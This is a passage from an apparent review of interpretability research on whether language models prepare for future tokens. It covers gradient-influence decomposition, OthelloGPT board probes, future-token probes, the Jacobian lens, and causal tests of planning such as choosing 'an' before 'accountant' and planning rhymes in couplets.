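A gradient describes only one training step, while a feature develops over thousands. Rofin and colleagues therefore train a model to the end and fit a linear probe to find the direction *w* that stands for the feature. They then measure how far the feature is from its final strength at each earlier moment of training. If $r_\theta$ is the hidden state for some text in the unfinished model, and $r_{\theta^*}$ is the hidden state for the same text in the finished one, the mismatch is

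$$R=\tfrac12\left(\langle w,r_\theta\rangle-\langle w,r_{\theta^*}\rangle\right)^2$$

where $\langle w,r\rangle$ is the strength of the feature in state *r*. The influence of one part of the gradient, *G*, is the rate at which *R* would rise if the weights moved along *G*:

$$I(G)=\langle\nabla_\theta R,\,G\rangle$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means that this part of the signal moves the feature toward its final strength, and a negative influence means that it moves the feature away from that strength.

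For example, suppose a feature's final strength for some text is 2 and its present strength is 0. The mismatch, half the squared difference, is then 2. In one step, the direct signal raises the strength by 0.03, the pre-cached signal raises it by 0.02, and the shared signal lowers it by 0.01. The mismatch falls by about 0.08, with the direct signal contributing 0.06, the pre-cached signal 0.04, and the shared signal −0.02. If the steps are small, the three signals' contributions over the whole run add up to the initial mismatch.

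The researchers have to train every model twice, because they don't know *w* until the first run is over. They repeat the run exactly, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, and calculate the influences as it goes. Saving all the gradients from the first run would make the second unnecessary, but would take up far too much disk space.

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Rofin and colleagues keep a separate running average for each of the three signals and apply the same step sizes to all of them, so the three contributions still add up to Adam's step.

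These sums describe one training run and don't show what would have happened if one of the signals had been missing. For instance, the pre-cached signal might start a feature early in training, and the direct signal might then account for most of its later growth. The direct signal would have the larger total, even though the feature might never have appeared without the pre-cached signal. To find out whether a feature depends on a particular signal, one has to remove that signal and train again.

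### Two tasks with known solutions

Rofin and colleagues first tried this on the two artificial tasks described earlier, in which ten random tokens determine the ten that follow. In Majority, the last ten tokens repeat the most common token of the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often came after "A".

They removed the pre-cached signal with myopic training. To limit circuit sharing, they gave the model one set of weights for the first half of the text and another for the second half, which can still read the states that the first set produced. They trained ten models of each kind and measured accuracy on the first token of the second half:

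| Task | Ordinary | Ordinary, separate weights | Myopic | Myopic, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Conditioned Majority | 99% | 100% | 76% | 76% |

The Majority task doesn't require preparation, but ordinary models kept track of the most common token from the beginning, while the next token was still random. The influence totals show that this feature came mostly from the shared signal until the tenth token, where it first helps predict the next token. The model learned to count because it needs the count at the end, and it also counts at earlier positions because they use the same weights, not because it is preparing for later tokens.

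In Conditioned Majority, the layer-1 mark on tokens that follow an "A" is useless for the next token throughout the first half. Circuit sharing could still supply it if it helped in the second half, but there the model mostly has to repeat a token, so knowing whether the previous one was "A" is of little use. That leaves only the pre-cached signal, which is why both kinds of myopic model failed. (They still got 76%, probably because a token that is common overall is also likely to be common after "A".)

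In models with separate weights, the influence totals confirm that the pre-cached signal produced the mark. Models with one set of weights showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that these models had found a less reliable shortcut instead of the two-layer solution.

### Does a model trained on Othello know the board?

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained to predict moves from only the list of squares played so far. Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether such a model keeps track of the board.

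There is good evidence that language models trained on Othello learn the layout of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models on the game and concluded that all of them had done so, with up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised test. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of the board one could guess without working out which discs had changed color. Knowing only who placed each disc gives an accuracy of about 80%. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares in OthelloGPT reached only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks the changes. But a linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached 99%, which suggests that the model tracks them from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

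On the skeptical side, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello models rely on the board when they learn something new. They randomly labeled every board 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few labeled games and had it label others. A model that works from the board should give two games the same label if they lead to the same position, and often different labels if they don't. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 out of 1 for telling different boards apart. A transformer never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

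Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network, and all five were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a model to write out the whole board, it made mistakes, but the wrong board often had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. They concluded that the model recovers just "enough of" the board to work out which moves can come next.

The training games also affect what the model learns. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that OthelloGPT, trained on random legal games, gives illegal moves a total probability of at most about 7% at any point in the game. They also describe an earlier finding that a version trained on real championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings led to the same board.

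### Useful and useless squares

Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation for both sets of findings. They trained a smaller, six-layer version of OthelloGPT on about 5 million random games. For each position, they called an occupied square useful if changing the color of its disc would change which moves are legal next, and useless otherwise. Linear probes decoded the useful squares better than the useless ones at every layer. The difference grew with depth, as one would expect if the upper layers mainly help predict the next token.

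They then calculated the influence of each signal on 16 squares in the middle of the board. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

| Signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct signal strengthens the useful squares and has no clear effect on the useless ones. This explains why the model represents useless squares less well, and why Vafa and colleagues found that it confuses boards that have the same legal moves. But the other two signals also strengthen the useless squares, so probes can still decode them better than chance.

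Most of the influence on the useless squares comes from the shared signal, not from preparation at those squares' own positions in the game. The total influence, estimated from the midpoint of each interval, is about 7.2, made up of 6.4 from the shared signal, 1.8 from the pre-cached signal and −1.0 from the direct signal. A disc that doesn't matter for one move will matter for others, and the model uses the same weights to track it throughout the game.

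Preparation may still be important for the board model as a whole. When Rofin and colleagues trained OthelloGPT myopically, training became much less stable, the model never predicted moves as well as the ordinary one, and probes decoded the board much less accurately. These large effects are compatible with the small pre-cached influence, because that influence covers only the training signal that passes through one particular state. If the state after move 10 prepares something for move 30, this counts as shared when the influence is measured at move 20. Myopic training removes all such links at once. Part of its effect may also come from where the researchers cut the signal, as with TinyStories.

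The Othello figures also come from a single training run, so the intervals don't reflect variation between runs. The test for useful squares changes only one disc at a time, so it may miss some squares that matter for the next move. If a move is legal because it traps discs along two different lines, changing one disc in either line leaves it legal. The test could then count both squares as useless, even though working out that the move is legal requires knowing what is on at least one of them.

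A high probe score also doesn't show that a model uses what the probe finds. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same transformer on Othello and on three variants with simpler rules. Probes decoded the board well in all four cases. But when the researchers edited the board in the hidden states, the predicted moves matched the edited board less well with each simplification of the rules. A feature that arises through circuit sharing could likewise be easy to decode at a position where the network doesn't use it.

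### Grammar and position in children's stories

Rofin and colleagues looked for features that might account for the large myopia gap in the TinyStories experiment, reported in an earlier section. They chose the ten most common parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and the ten most common grammatical relations between words. Each training text was a 64-token piece cut from a longer story, so they also included each token's position in the original story, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. This feature is more informative about the story as a whole.

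Probes for the grammatical features did about as well on myopic models as on ordinary ones. In the ordinary models, the direct signal influenced these features clearly more than the pre-cached signal did in all four layers. The models therefore don't need the signal from later tokens to learn simple grammar. This is plausible, because whether the current word is a noun or a verb greatly narrows what can follow it.

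For the feature representing position in the story, the pre-cached signal had more influence than the direct signal in layers 2 and 3, but less in layer 1. The effect appeared partway through training, which suggests that the model was developing a mechanism that used the feature at later positions. The feature could help predict many later tokens, since children's stories introduce characters at the beginning and wrap things up at the end, but it may help little in predicting any particular next word.

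The influence totals alone don't prove that a model needs the later signal to learn this feature. One feature is also unlikely to account for the whole gap, so most of it remains unexplained.

### Estimating the ratio in a finished model

Repeating a training run takes too much compute for large models. For Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues used an estimate that needs only the finished model. They removed a feature at one position and measured how much this changed the predictions of the next token and of later ones.

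To find the features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large collection. Theirs had 16,384 directions for layer 15. For each one, they collected texts in which the feature was especially strong, along with the ten tokens that followed, and set its strength to zero at the strongest position *i*. Let $d_j$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for token *j* with and without the feature. This is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are the same. The ratio is

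$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

If removing a feature changes the next-token prediction by 0.10 nats and later predictions by a total of 0.30 nats, *Q* is 3. Rofin and colleagues show that *Q* approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence if the model predicts text perfectly and the change is small enough for a linear approximation. The approximation holds only near the finished model, so *Q* doesn't describe how the feature developed. *Q* also leaves out the shared signal, which had the largest influence on the useless squares in Othello.

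After dropping features that hardly affected any prediction, the researchers had 14,565 left. Many features at both ends of the range were related to programming. A feature for HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets had the lowest value, 0.002. A feature for the word "An" was also near the bottom, at 0.011. A feature for programming terms associated with class and method definitions had the highest value, about 13,700.

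To test this pattern, they sorted all the features into two groups, those related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure, and the rest. *Q* varied more in the first group, where one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 5, compared with 3.4 in the second. Adding high-*Q* features to the hidden states while the model generated text also made it write more code and punctuation, while low-*Q* features had no such effect.

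Rofin and colleagues take this as a sign that models need pre-caching for tasks that resemble formal computation, such as tracking the structure of a program. Code does seem to require it, because an opening bracket or a function's name can determine what must appear many tokens later. But *Q* can also be high because the immediate effect is tiny. If removing the top feature changed later predictions by 1 nat in total, a ratio of 13,700 would mean that it changed the next prediction by only 0.00007 nats. Part of the pattern may arise because code contains many tokens that are almost certain from the context, and removing one feature hardly affects the predictions of those tokens.

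The sorting is rough as well. One language model described the features, and another used those descriptions to assign each feature to a group. The "Syntax or text structure" group also covers much that has nothing to do with formal reasoning.

### Is this strong evidence for breadcrumbs?

Wu and colleagues had proposed pre-caching as a possible reason for look-ahead, meaning that one can decode tokens beyond the next from a hidden state. If pre-caching were the main reason, features with a high *Q* should be the most useful for decoding future tokens. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict later tokens, up to five positions ahead, from Gemma 2's hidden states. They then measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions that a map relied on most.

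The correlation with *Q* was negative at every distance. Features whose effects come mainly later contributed less to look-ahead than features whose effects are mostly immediate. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis and conclude that look-ahead comes from similarity between the features that predict different tokens, not from implicit planning.

The result suggests that much of what a linear map can decode about the future, up to a few tokens ahead, comes from features that also matter for the next token. It is much weaker evidence against pre-caching.

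One problem is that *Q* is a ratio, so a feature can have a high *Q* but little effect on later tokens. Suppose removing feature A changes the next prediction by 0.50 nats and later ones by 0.50 in total, while for feature B the changes are 0.001 and 0.05. B has a *Q* of 50 and A has a *Q* of 1, yet A has ten times as much effect on later tokens. If the linear maps rely on features like A, the correlation will be negative even though the maps use the features that affect later tokens most. Training may also have strengthened A partly because of its later benefits, but we couldn't tell that from the finished model.

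Prepared information also does not have to identify a future token. In Wu and colleagues' task with the sines, the model stores sin(10*x*) at each position only because later answers depend on it. But each later answer also depends on nine other sines and a coin toss, so a linear map from one state would predict any single later answer poorly, even though this is the clearest known case of pre-caching. Similarly, the mark that an induction head uses guides where later positions attend, and a record of which brackets are still open in a program restricts what can come later without determining the token at a fixed distance. If much of the preparation in Gemma 2 took such forms, we would expect the negative correlation.

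How far ahead the information reaches depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that hidden computation carried information mainly about the next few tokens when the text followed a formal grammar. In a path-finding task, where the model has to know the goal to choose the first step, it also carried a comparatively large amount of information about tokens further away. A linear map that reaches only five tokens ahead could miss most of this longer-range information.

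Finally, the formal version of the breadcrumbs hypothesis is about the size of the myopia gap, and a correlation between features of one finished model doesn't measure that. Rofin and colleagues' own TinyStories models had a large gap.

A more direct test would be to train the same model with and without the signal from later tokens, and compare how well a probe can decode future tokens from each. If the probe did equally well on both, the later losses couldn't be the reason future tokens are decodable. Rofin and colleagues had both kinds of model for TinyStories, but they probed only for grammar and position in the story.

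## Reading future tokens out of hidden states

The linear maps that Rofin and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 are probes for future tokens. Such probes can show how far ahead a hidden state contains information about later tokens, and in what kinds of text, but they can't show why it contains that information.

### Training a probe for a later token

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the hidden state at position *i* contains information about the token *k* positions later. (For *k* = 1, this is just the next token.) The researcher runs the language model on many texts and collects pairs, each made up of a hidden state and the token that came *k* positions after it. The probe then learns to predict the token from the state. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used linear probes, which turn a hidden state *h* into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

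$$p=\operatorname{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Training the probe adjusts the matrix *W* and the vector *b* to lower the cross-entropy loss on the later tokens, and leaves the language model unchanged. Each combination of layer and distance has its own probe. Researchers score each probe on texts left out of its training. They often use top-5 accuracy, the share of predictions where the true token is among the probe's five most probable tokens.

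Even a probe that learned nothing from the hidden states would get some of these right, because a few tokens are very common. Suppose "the", "of", "and", the comma and the period make up 20% of all tokens. A probe that always guessed these five would have a top-5 accuracy of 20% at any distance, so a trained probe should at least score higher than that. Ma and Rui compared their probes with a similar baseline that predicts tokens only from how often they occur.

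Beating this baseline doesn't show much, because a hidden state usually contains information about the current token, and that token alone can be enough to predict later ones. If a story begins with "Once", the third word after it is probably "time". To show that the state holds more than information about the current token, the probe would have to beat a predictor that gets only that token. Showing that the state holds more than anyone could guess from the text would require beating a good predictor that gets the whole text so far.

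What a probe can find also depends on who wrote the text. If a person wrote it, the probe can at best find the model's expectations about someone else's words. A hidden state could contain a plan for what comes later only if the model wrote the text. Ma and Rui had their models continue each text by always choosing the most likely token. The text so far then determines the continuation, so a probe's failure to predict it can't be due to random choices.

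### How far ahead the information reaches

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of whether a single hidden state is enough to predict the tokens that follow. It found that hidden states do contain information about later tokens. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the earlier paper didn't call this planning. More recent studies have measured how quickly this information decreases for tokens further ahead.

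Ma and Rui had three models, one each from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, the collection of mixed text that Wu and colleagues also used. They trained probes on the continuations of 1,000 passages and tested them on the other 200. Accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than guessing from word frequency at any layer of any model. The test covered about 21,000 predictions, so the margin of error was only about half a percentage point.

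The hidden states may still contain information about the eighth token that these probes missed. Since 200 passages gave 21,000 predictions, the 1,000 training passages probably gave about 105,000, while the matrix *W* has 250 million entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and hidden states of 5,000 numbers. Many tokens appear rarely or never in so little text, so the probe can learn almost nothing about the states that precede them. But the same kind of probe did far better on rhyming couplets, where the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the end of the first line, so the method can detect information at this distance when the hidden states contain enough of it.

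Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested a different kind of text, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer a question. Their probe needs far less training data for each token in the vocabulary because it borrows the language model's own output matrix, *L*. If *h* is a hidden state written as a row of numbers, the probe computes

$$p=\operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{GeLU}\big((h+e_k)A\big)\,B\,L\big)$$

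The learned vector $e_k$ indicates how far ahead to predict. The matrix *A* compresses the state to 256 numbers, GeLU, a simple non-linear function, transforms them, and the matrix *B* expands the result to the state's original size. For states of 5,000 numbers, *A* and *B* together have only about 2.6 million entries.

The researchers used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained further on their 12 tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model's reasoning was much shorter and more regular, so they treated its results as an upper limit on how much look-ahead to expect.

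In the smaller model, top-5 accuracy generally fell as the distance grew from one token to eight, and it fell most on questions about factual knowledge. Accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens. The researchers' notation suggests that the first of these is the ordinary next token, in which case only the second counts as look-ahead. Qwen3-32B showed a similar decline, with much lower accuracy on every task.

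The probes could predict tokens further ahead only on tasks with a regular structure, such as Parity and Cycle. In Parity, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a long string. In Cycle, it must determine whether a list of arrows between points leads from one given point to another. The written reasoning on such tasks repeats the same pattern at every step, so a few tokens are enough to reveal the form of the next several. The longer reach may therefore reflect the regularity of the text more than how far ahead the model prepares.

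These token-by-token figures come from the last layer. Next-token training shapes that layer only for the next prediction, as the gradient argument showed, so it is not the most obvious place to look for preparation. Xu and colleagues looked for the final answer instead of nearby tokens and got their best results from layers between the middle and the end of the network.

### Answers, lengths and topics

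A model's hidden states might contain rough information about the upcoming text without specifying the exact words. Some researchers have therefore trained probes to predict a property of the whole response.

Xu and colleagues used a probe to look for the final answer at every point in the reasoning. On Parity, the probe stayed near chance until the model had finished counting. It gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models after the next-to-last digit, then 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B after the last digit. On Cycle, the answer became readable only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

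Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic" planning horizon. (This is a fourth use of the word, for how far ahead a probe can read, and is unrelated to blocking the training signal.) But a model could have a plan before it has computed the answer, just as someone who decides to add up a column of numbers has a plan before they know the total. The Parity result shows that the model doesn't compute the answer in advance, which is why it needs to write out the steps. The result doesn't show whether the model's early hidden states represent the procedure it is about to follow.

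On easier questions, such as those testing common sense, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions from Qwen3-32B's states were less accurate than the model's own answers when it had to respond without reasoning. They look more like a weak form of the model's first guess than the result of reasoning it has already done internally.

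The first guess is still useful for deciding when to skip reasoning. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip it whenever the probe was very confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the commonsense questions and none of the Parity problems, and its average accuracy across tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

A probe trained to predict the length of the reasoning did well on Parity. The reasoning in that task goes through the digits one at a time, so its length is roughly proportional to the length of the input. The probe could therefore do well using only information about the question, even if the model doesn't represent how many steps it will take. On Cycle, where the length depends on the path between the two points, the probe did badly.

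Predicting properties of whole stories and paragraphs raises a similar problem. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict properties of model-written stories from the hidden states at the prompt. Pochinkov (2025) tried to decode the topic of a new paragraph from hidden states just before it, using Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model describe its content. Hanna and Ameisen reject the inference from successful decoding to planning, which they say both studies make, and an appendix to their paper gives evidence against it in the case of Dong and colleagues.

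A probe at the prompt is also limited because the hidden states there depend only on the prompt. If a model writes ten different stories in response to the same request, the states before the first word are identical for all ten, so a probe can predict what the stories tend to have in common but not how they differ. If the request was for a story about a dragon, finding "dragon" in the hidden states is no surprise. A more convincing result would be finding a property that this model's stories usually share but that a good reader couldn't predict from the request.

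### Words that a hidden state tends to produce

A probe finds correlations between hidden states and the tokens that follow. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic instead measured causal effects, by calculating how a small change to a hidden state affects the model's output at the current position and later ones. They worked mostly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

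Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position *t*, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the final state at the same or a later position *t′*. The method, which they call the Jacobian lens, averages the derivative of the second with respect to the first:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of the tokens that such a state tends to make the model produce. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, so it includes effects up to 127 tokens later. For later positions, the derivative is the same kind of quantity as the middle factor in the off-diagonal gradient terms.

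The lens combines a state's effects on the present position and all later ones into a single list of words, so it doesn't predict which token will appear at a given distance. A word near the top of the list may be one that the state promotes immediately, later, or at both points. Gurnee and colleagues also tried versions that counted only effects on the present position or only effects on later ones, and report that their main results didn't depend much on the choice.

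Many of the words on the list never appear in the output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", though the model answers "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". The model was using the idea of a spider to work out its next token, not preparing to output the word later.

In other cases, the lens shows a word the model will say later. The researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as an animal, but not to reveal it yet. While the model was still processing the request, its eventual answer was already at or near the top of the lens's list. This typically didn't happen in the base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant.

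That comparison used only seven prompts, but it suggests that look-ahead in a finished assistant doesn't necessarily come from next-token pretraining. One possible reason is that a base model treats the request as text that anyone might continue, whereas the assistant's later training makes it likely to start its own response.

The lens also found a planned rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which is much better evidence of planning than just finding "fight" in the hidden state.

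### Why decoding a word doesn't show planning

Some text is predictable without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from any hidden state, but the model only has to add two to the previous number.

The same thing happens with words. Gurnee and colleagues wrote lists of 80 words from one category, such as animals, and gave them to the model. After the first few words, nearly all 80 had appeared near the top of the lens's output at some layer, including those the model hadn't reached yet. The model couldn't have been planning the lists, since the researchers had written them. Representing the category was enough to bring up its other members. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had already read were present at any point. A probe for later words in a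 story about animals could likewise succeed just because the model represents the category.

A probe sometimes computes the later token itself instead of reading it from the model's hidden state. Suppose a text contains the problem 17 × 24, and the hidden state contains both numbers but not their product. A large enough probe, trained on many such problems, could learn to multiply and output 408 even if the model hadn't started the calculation. Flexible probes can also memorize which answers go with which training examples, as Ma and Rui point out. Linear probes, like those in Wu and colleagues' sine task, reduce this risk.

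But even a linear probe can give the final answer without showing the model's intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues compared their Jacobian lens with the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. For one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed the model going from "color" to "Mars" to "red" over successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" almost from the start of that sequence. The researchers suggest that it had learned to detect the type of answer coming and output the most likely answer of that type. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over an untrained method came entirely from a term that is the same for every input, so there it did little more than the word-frequency baseline.

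Finally, a hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. Ma and Rui raise this possibility for their own rhyme probes, which did well at the line break before the second line. The probes could be accurate there because attention had copied information about the rhyming word to the line break, even if no later step read it from that position.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments shows how large the difference can be. They gave the model eight short passages, one of them in Spanish, and set four tasks for each. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the language changed partway through. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. But when the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", only the answers to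 the first two changed. The model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must have represented the language in some other way when writing the continuation, even though the word "Spanish" was just as easy to decode.

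## Changing hidden states to test for plans

To learn whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers change the hidden state and see what happens to the text.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for plans by changing hidden states in a task modeled on the story probes of Dong and colleagues. They gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second one that introduced a new animal. In some of the models, a probe on the last position of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the hidden states at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the states had determined the choice, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in more than 70% the animal didn't change. The choice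 might still have depended on other positions, but the probe's success was poor evidence of a plan at the last position of the prompt.

### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. After reading *n* tokens, a model is planning if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept *t* that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1.
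- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare the way for *t*.

Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". If a model represents Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" two words later, that would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so there is no backward planning. The city stored at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would fail the second condition for the same reason.

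Backward planning is harder for a model to learn than forward planning, which only requires storing something and retrieving it later. To plan backward, the model must also learn which earlier words suit the goal, and the reasons they suit it differ from case to case. "Accountant" needs "an" before it because it starts with a vowel sound, while a line of verse ending in "rabbit" needs an earlier phrase that makes the rabbit fit the meaning.

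Backward planning is also harder to test. For forward planning, researchers can change the representation and check whether the later word changes. For backward planning, they also have to show that the words in between changed, and that the new words suit the new goal better than the old ones did, because disturbing the hidden states could change those words without making them fit the goal.

### Three kinds of intervention

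In activation patching, researchers run a model on two texts and copy a hidden state from one run into the other. If the first text ends in "fear" and the second in "fright", copying the state for "fear" into the second run shows what the model would do if only the state at that position were different.

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state instead of replacing it. One way to find the direction is to average the states at the end of many lines that rhyme with "light", do the same for lines that rhyme with "sing", and subtract the second average from the first.

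A feature circuit gives a more detailed picture but takes more work. Researchers first train a transcoder, a second network that imitates a feedforward block using many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. A feature that responds mainly to texts about accountants, for example, gets the label "accountant". The researchers then map the path from the input to the prediction by calculating how much each active feature raises or lowers the others and the scores of possible next tokens.

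The map is only a hypothesis about the model. A transcoder imitates the original network imperfectly, and the calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, so the map misses any feature that works by changing where the model attends. Researchers therefore test the map by removing or strengthening features in the real model.

### "An" because of "accountant"

The shortest plan extends one word past the next word. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if the word after that will be "accountant", but "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen compiled 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 require "a" and 105 require "an". In a second test, with 360 items, the model had to continue sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The next word should be "is", because the number that follows it is 1.

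They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them recognized more than 80% of the cases that needed "a", but a model that always wrote "a" would get every one of those right. The cases that needed the rarer word are more informative:

| Qwen-3 model | Cases that need "an" | Cases that need "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | none right | mostly wrong |
| 4B | some right | just below chance |
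| 8B | more right than at 4B | all right |
| 14B | over 80% right | all right |

The small models could subtract, even though they failed to choose "is". When the researchers supplied the verb, even the smallest model gave the right number. It did so even after the wrong verb, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". The model could work out the answer when it had to write it, but it didn't use the answer to choose the verb one word earlier.

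In the 14-billion-parameter model, the circuit for the first example contained features for "accountant" at the word "is", before the model had written the article. These activated other features that raised the probability of "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the planned word's features in cases the models got right, and multiplied them by five in cases they got wrong. When the right article was "an", removing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely. Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these seem to have the same mechanism but use it less reliably. When the smaller models failed, far fewer of the planned word's features were active than when they succeeded.

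Boosting randomly chosen features from the same position didn't help, so the improvement wasn't a general effect of disturbing the model. But when the correct answer was "a", neither removing nor boosting the planned word's features had much effect. If a model writes "a" by default, it needs the plan only when "a" is wrong, and "a" was correct in 77% of the test cases.

Hanna and Ameisen also had to rule out a simpler explanation, that the direction representing "accountant" might resemble the one that raises the score of "an". Strengthening "accountant" would then favor "an" directly, without the model working out the article from the noun. To isolate this direct effect, they boosted and removed the "accountant" features again while holding all the model's other features fixed. Boosting now did harm as often as it helped, and removal did less damage than before. Most of the influence must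 therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would involve no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the same kind of mechanism appears. Their reply is reasonable, but in both tests the model plans only one word past the next.

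The mechanism isn't general either. In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. They got at most 60% of the "la" cases right, and changing features had little effect, mainly because few features for the planned noun were active. In Chinese, which the Qwen models handle better, a number needs a measure word that depends on the noun, like "loaf" for bread in English. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the noun features between ten sentences, the measure word changed as expected in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% at best. About half of this change remained when they allowed only direct effects, so the Chinese evidence for a separate planning step is weaker.

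These models were all finished assistants. The researchers also ran the two English tests on the base models, which did slightly better at "an" but much worse at "is". Pretraining therefore seems to be enough for "an". Doing the sums with animals may depend on the mathematics that developers emphasize after pretraining.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

Rhyming couplets allow a test over a longer span of text, because the first line constrains the last word of the second long before the model writes it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied couplets by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

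The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for that rhyme, which in turn activated features for words that might complete it. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line freely and choosing a rhyme only at the end.

With the "rabbit" features suppressed at the line break, the model tended to end on "habit" instead. Adding a feature for "green", taken from another poem, could also make the model end on a word that didn't rhyme. Of the positions tested, only the line break had this effect.

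The words in between changed as well. The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit. When those features were suppressed, the model wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit", a construction that suits the new ending. This is evidence that both conditions hold over a distance of several words.

To test how often this works, Lindsey and colleagues added the "rabbit" and "green" features to the model's hidden states for a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line on the matching word in 70% of cases. That figure measures only forward planning, since a line can end in "green" without its earlier words leading up to it. They showed the results for four of the poems, and in some the line leads up to the new word. A line about shelves of books became one about stories that make the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit".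 Others are less convincing, such as one about a robot "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the "rabbit" lines ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature stands for the animal as well as the word.

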